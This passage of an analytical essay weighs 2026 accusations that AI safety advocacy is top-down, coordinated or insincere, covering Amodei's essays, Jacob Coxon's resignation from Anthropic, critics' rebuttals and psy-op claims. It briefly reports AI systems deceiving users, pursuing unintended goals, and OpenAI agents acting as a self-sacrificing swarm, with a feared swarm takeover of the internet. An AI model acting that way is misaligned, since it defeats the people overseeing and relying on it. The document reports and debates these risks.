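Weiss-Blatt's best point, that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots, doesn't depend on the polls. A legislator who receives letters from ten organisations urging the same law will probably take them for ten separate judgements. If eight of the ten depend on one funder, which chose to support groups that already agreed with it, he has learned much less than he thinks. Adelstein called the movement "more fragmented and less sinister" than his opponents claimed. The groups on Weiss-Blatt's map may well disagree and rarely coordinate, but the legislator could still overcount them.

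Open Philanthropy's spokesperson praised scientific progress, described concern about the risks as "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and said the organisation supported thoughtful nonpartisan work to manage them. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the risks are invented, but it does not address how independent the grantees are.

Sacks, a venture capitalist whose firm is Craft Ventures, had interests of his own and had long wanted little or no regulation. That is a reason to check his figures, but it doesn't make Weiss-Blatt's map wrong.

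### Amodei in June, Coxon in September

The accusations became much louder in 2026 and centred on Anthropic. On 10 June, Amodei asked for binding regulation of the most powerful models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His "most emblematic example" of the danger was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage AI could do to computer security. He thought biological risks might come next, and that "serious AI autonomy risks may not be far behind".

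He listed the dangers in the order he expected them to arrive, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for an order of importance. He did include loss of control among the four dangers for which he wanted outsiders to test models, along with cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research that could speed up the others. He also wrote that by 2023 or 2024 Anthropic had clearly seen that autonomous misbehaviour might, in extreme cases, "threaten humanity itself".

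Outsiders mostly took away the security argument. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* presents Mythos as Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's example of a national security threat, and The Decoder described his plan for an alliance of democracies as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Axios' same-day report, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

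Amodei also openly acknowledged second-best advocacy, an admission Leahy and Alfour might have welcomed in 2023. He said many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip controls. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible," he wrote. Politics wasn't his only reason for concentrating on them. He also thought nobody had known what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have targeted the wrong ones. He said this was why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

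On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In the third of seven viral posts, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he said, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear in private.

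*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's full reply, which began "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" and quotes Amodei as telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

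By then Amodei had published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), in which he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He no longer led with hackers. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's agents had acted as a swarm, sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

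| | Main danger named | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Hacking now; biological weapons and AI autonomy perhaps soon | Mandatory outside tests, and government power to block a release |
| Coxon, 8 September | A race to self-improving superintelligence | Agreements between laboratories, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models |
| Amodei, 12 September | Self-improving AI and misaligned swarms of agents | Outside evaluators inside each company, then limits on speed that companies and governments agree |

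As the blogger paddo points out, the two men agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy, since Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That suspicion was fair in September, but it looks too harsh now that Anthropic has paused releases of new advanced models, as it did at the end of November.

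### What Anthropic had already published

The public record from before September mostly doesn't show executives avoiding the subject or making light of it, which is evidence against Coxon's claim that they were more frightened in private.

In a statement on the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic said its research had produced significant evidence that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals unless developers train them very carefully. That November, in the LessWrong post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) wrote that most current models seemed pretty well aligned but that he remained "very worried about alignment in the future". Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* discussed the risk that AI might "go rogue and overpower humanity" before discussing misuse, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The think tank IFP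 reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

Hubinger adapted his 2025 post from a document he had written for Anthropic's staff about a month earlier, so it offers a rare chance to compare what someone inside a laboratory told colleagues with what he then told the public. In both, he explained why alignment worried him. He may have softened the public version, but he clearly didn't replace his fear with a more respectable one.

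So Anthropic had not concealed that it feared losing control of AI. But Coxon's claim is about tone, and documents are a poor test of that. A chief executive can write in a long, footnoted essay that AI might threaten humanity and still sound calm on television. Hubinger's reply confirmed the fear but didn't address whether executives tone it down for the press. Coxon also had limited time to compare what Anthropic's executives said in private and in public. Accounts of how long he worked there conflict, but even by the sympathetic ones, he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI.

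Amodei has made an even stronger accusation, though against the industry rather than himself. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), on an interview from that same weekend, quotes him in its headline as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks.

The change between June and September looks more like a response to events than the revelation of a hidden agenda. In June he wrote that stricter measures might become necessary but "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Three months later he wanted to slow down, and he gave reasons that outsiders could examine. He hadn't hidden his views on a halt either, writing in September that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

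Still, a legislator who read only the June essay, or an article about it, could have concluded that hackers were the main problem. Amodei mentioned loss of control but used hacking as his main example, with good reason, since the hacking had happened and the loss of control had not. A sentence saying which danger he thought most serious would have prevented the confusion.

### The critics' best case

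The most detailed attack on Coxon came from Ben Goertzel, who is not a neutral party, having spent much of his career trying to build AGI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon belonged to an organised movement that feared AI before he joined either company, and that he timed his resignation with the help of its media network. Goertzel says the public mistook him for a programmer who had become alarmed by his own work. He concedes that the fear seems heartfelt.

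Some of the publicity was coordinated. Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. In paddo's view, this was an ordinary press embargo that anyone leaving with a message might arrange. Companies launch products the same way.

Goertzel's point about Coxon's past is harder to dismiss. If it is accurate, Coxon told the truth about what he feared but left many people with a false idea of where the fear came from. He wrote that he had spent three years doing this research and was resigning. He never wrote that the work had changed his mind, but most readers would infer that it had. The headline on Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), which carried the Associated Press report, said he quit "in alarm at what he saw".

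How much this matters depends on why a reader believed him. A reader who thought he was a convert would have seen his resignation as fresh evidence of danger, and should now discount it. A reader interested in what AI researchers say among themselves loses much less, because someone already worried can still report what colleagues told him, though he may pay more attention to those who agree with him. His earlier conviction is also evidence against the idea that his posts were marketing for Anthropic.

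Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, considers extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that people lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus valued the posts for showing what people in the laboratories think, even though he thinks they are wrong.

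The case against Amodei rests mostly on his commercial interests. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says his fears would conveniently crush his competitors, and argues that being an insider lends credibility to his most sweeping statements. Karpf (2026) makes a better version of this argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf, who studies what technology executives write, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, talking of a $30 trillion market and reporting profits for two quarters in a row. Karpf asks who should set the pace, a question that doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere.

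A company in the lead has something to gain from a rule that slows everybody equally. If Anthropic is three months ahead and all the companies agree to move at half speed, rivals will need six months instead of three to reach its current position, and Anthropic will keep the customers who want the best model for longer. It will also give up some of what it would have earned by moving faster, so the net effect on its profits is hard to predict. A legislator can ask whether the rule would be a good one if the company in last place had proposed it, and whether someone other than Anthropic will check that Anthropic obeys. Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company partly addresses the second question, but the promise is voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it.

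Hubinger, the head of alignment science at a company about to sell shares, has said that the company lacks a plan for controlling its product. Skeptics have long thought that AI companies talk about destroying humanity to make their products seem all-powerful, but that doesn't explain his statement, because the company has little reason to want him to say this.

### Psy-ops on both sides of the Pacific

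Others went further than Goertzel. Elon Musk called Coxon's post a "psy-op", a military term for propaganda, which people now apply to anything they think is staged. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, collects such accusations without judging whether any is true. Sacks took the absence of "doomer" groups in China as a sign that someone had manufactured the American ones. President Trump alleged "a SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China when he wrote about opposition to AI and data centres. He also posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

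After Amodei's September essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, denounced a "hidden agenda" to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked about Amodei's concerns, warned against "fearmongering".

American and Chinese accusers each claim that the same proposal secretly serves the other side, and they can't both be right. The Chinese reading has more evidence behind it, but Amodei didn't hide his agenda. He had written in June that democracies should share advanced chips with one another and work together to deny them to adversaries. Anthropic had already made a similar case in its *2028* paper. The September essay promised time for safety work without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes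 him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

This openness makes the last of Amodei's three steps, coordination with authoritarian governments, harder, because he has told China, the most important of them, that he wants it to stay behind. National security framing is useful in Washington partly because it treats China as the opponent, but people in Beijing can read it too. Two weeks earlier, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had argued in a commentary that American efforts to restrain dangerous AI abroad wouldn't look sincere until American companies faced real scrutiny at home. Binding rules on American laboratories would answer that objection better than any change of wording.

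Some Americans also doubted the China argument. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

Siegel compares the psy-op claims to one from the Cold War. In October 1982 President Reagan alleged that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating the honest supporters of a nuclear freeze. A Soviet-backed body, the World Peace Council, had funded some Western peace groups, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee later said that Soviet agents had had no significant influence on the movement. Donors may likewise fund AI safety groups without controlling them.

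### Ten thousand posts

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts pushing the attack on safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of argument. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", for example, and others tied AI safety to the "woke left" or attacked METR, which evaluates AI models. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but every one spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

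Much of the material came from an overlapping set of accounts connected to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. They included the industry-affiliated advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of that advocacy. Another was Alliance for the Future, which Johnston calls a "dark-money" group, meaning one that doesn't disclose its donors. The White House shared a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

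Johnston concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He grants that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think the fears are hype.

His evidence has much the same weakness as Weiss-Blatt's. Both started with people making an argument and then found money and connections among them. People who post about AI all day tend to work in it or invest in it, so an equally careful search would turn up ties among the most vocal people on any side. Hundreds of people reacting separately to the biggest AI story of the year could also be expected to produce shared phrases and a sudden spike. To show coordination, either researcher would need something like messages in which people agreed what to post.

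Johnston founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies and presses them to keep their safety commitments, so he belongs to the broad movement that these accounts were attacking. His analysis is useful for showing who took part and when, but it warrants about as much caution as Weiss-Blatt's map.

### Framing, funding or opponents

Few of these accusers complained about what the adviser did in the half-hour briefing. Weiss-Blatt's remark about paperclips and Coxon's about executives are exceptions, though Coxon was on the advocates' side. The critics of 2023 thought advocates talked too much about long-term danger, and Sacks objected to warnings about "Godlike" AI. The bluntest statement drew the largest backlash.

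Strategic framing probably did not cause most of the hostility. The arguments Johnston catalogued were older than Coxon's posts, and opponents of SB 1047 had already used the China argument in 2024. Opponents with money at stake would have attacked a cautious message as well as a candid one, though candour on this scale gave them much more reason to act quickly.

Funding ties did more damage than framing because critics of the funding had true facts to cite. Open Philanthropy paid fellows in government, and someone who co-wrote a supposedly neutral report launched a super PAC on the day the report came out. These facts don't show that anyone was insincere, but reporters would have had less to expose if advocates had disclosed them early and prominently.

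How far any of this should change a legislator's mind depends on who is talking. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that a campaign group is hiding its real reasons, and then an opponent of regulation says that it is. The opponent might say so about 90% of groups that hide their reasons and 80% of groups that don't, since the charge is useful to him either way. By Bayes' rule the legislator should move only to

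(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%

If one of the group's own leaders says it, the result is very different. Perhaps 10% of groups with something to hide ever have a leader who admits it, and 1% of the others have one who says so by mistake:

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.03 / 0.037 ≈ 81%

The figures are invented, but the real evidence follows the same pattern. Sacks, Musk and the Global Times supplied almost no evidence of a gap between what advocates say and what they fear. Olivia Jimenez and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie did supply such evidence when describing their own colleagues and allies.

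Polls provide little evidence about whether the public trusts advocates less than before. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's salience to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year, but people can pay more attention to a warning because they believe it or because they distrust it. Sacks's figure of 39% measures opinions of AI, and a low number might mean that people agree with the advocates. The national panel that rated AI scientists below climate scientists ended in 2025, so it can't show how the events of September affected trust.

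Politicians' reactions are a little more informative. Senator Ted Cruz, a critic of AI regulation, called Coxon's posts "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders cited the admissions of "the very people building this technology" in support of a pause. Even Trump had softened by early November, when Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. He still opposed robust regulation but no longer treated the whole subject as a hoax.
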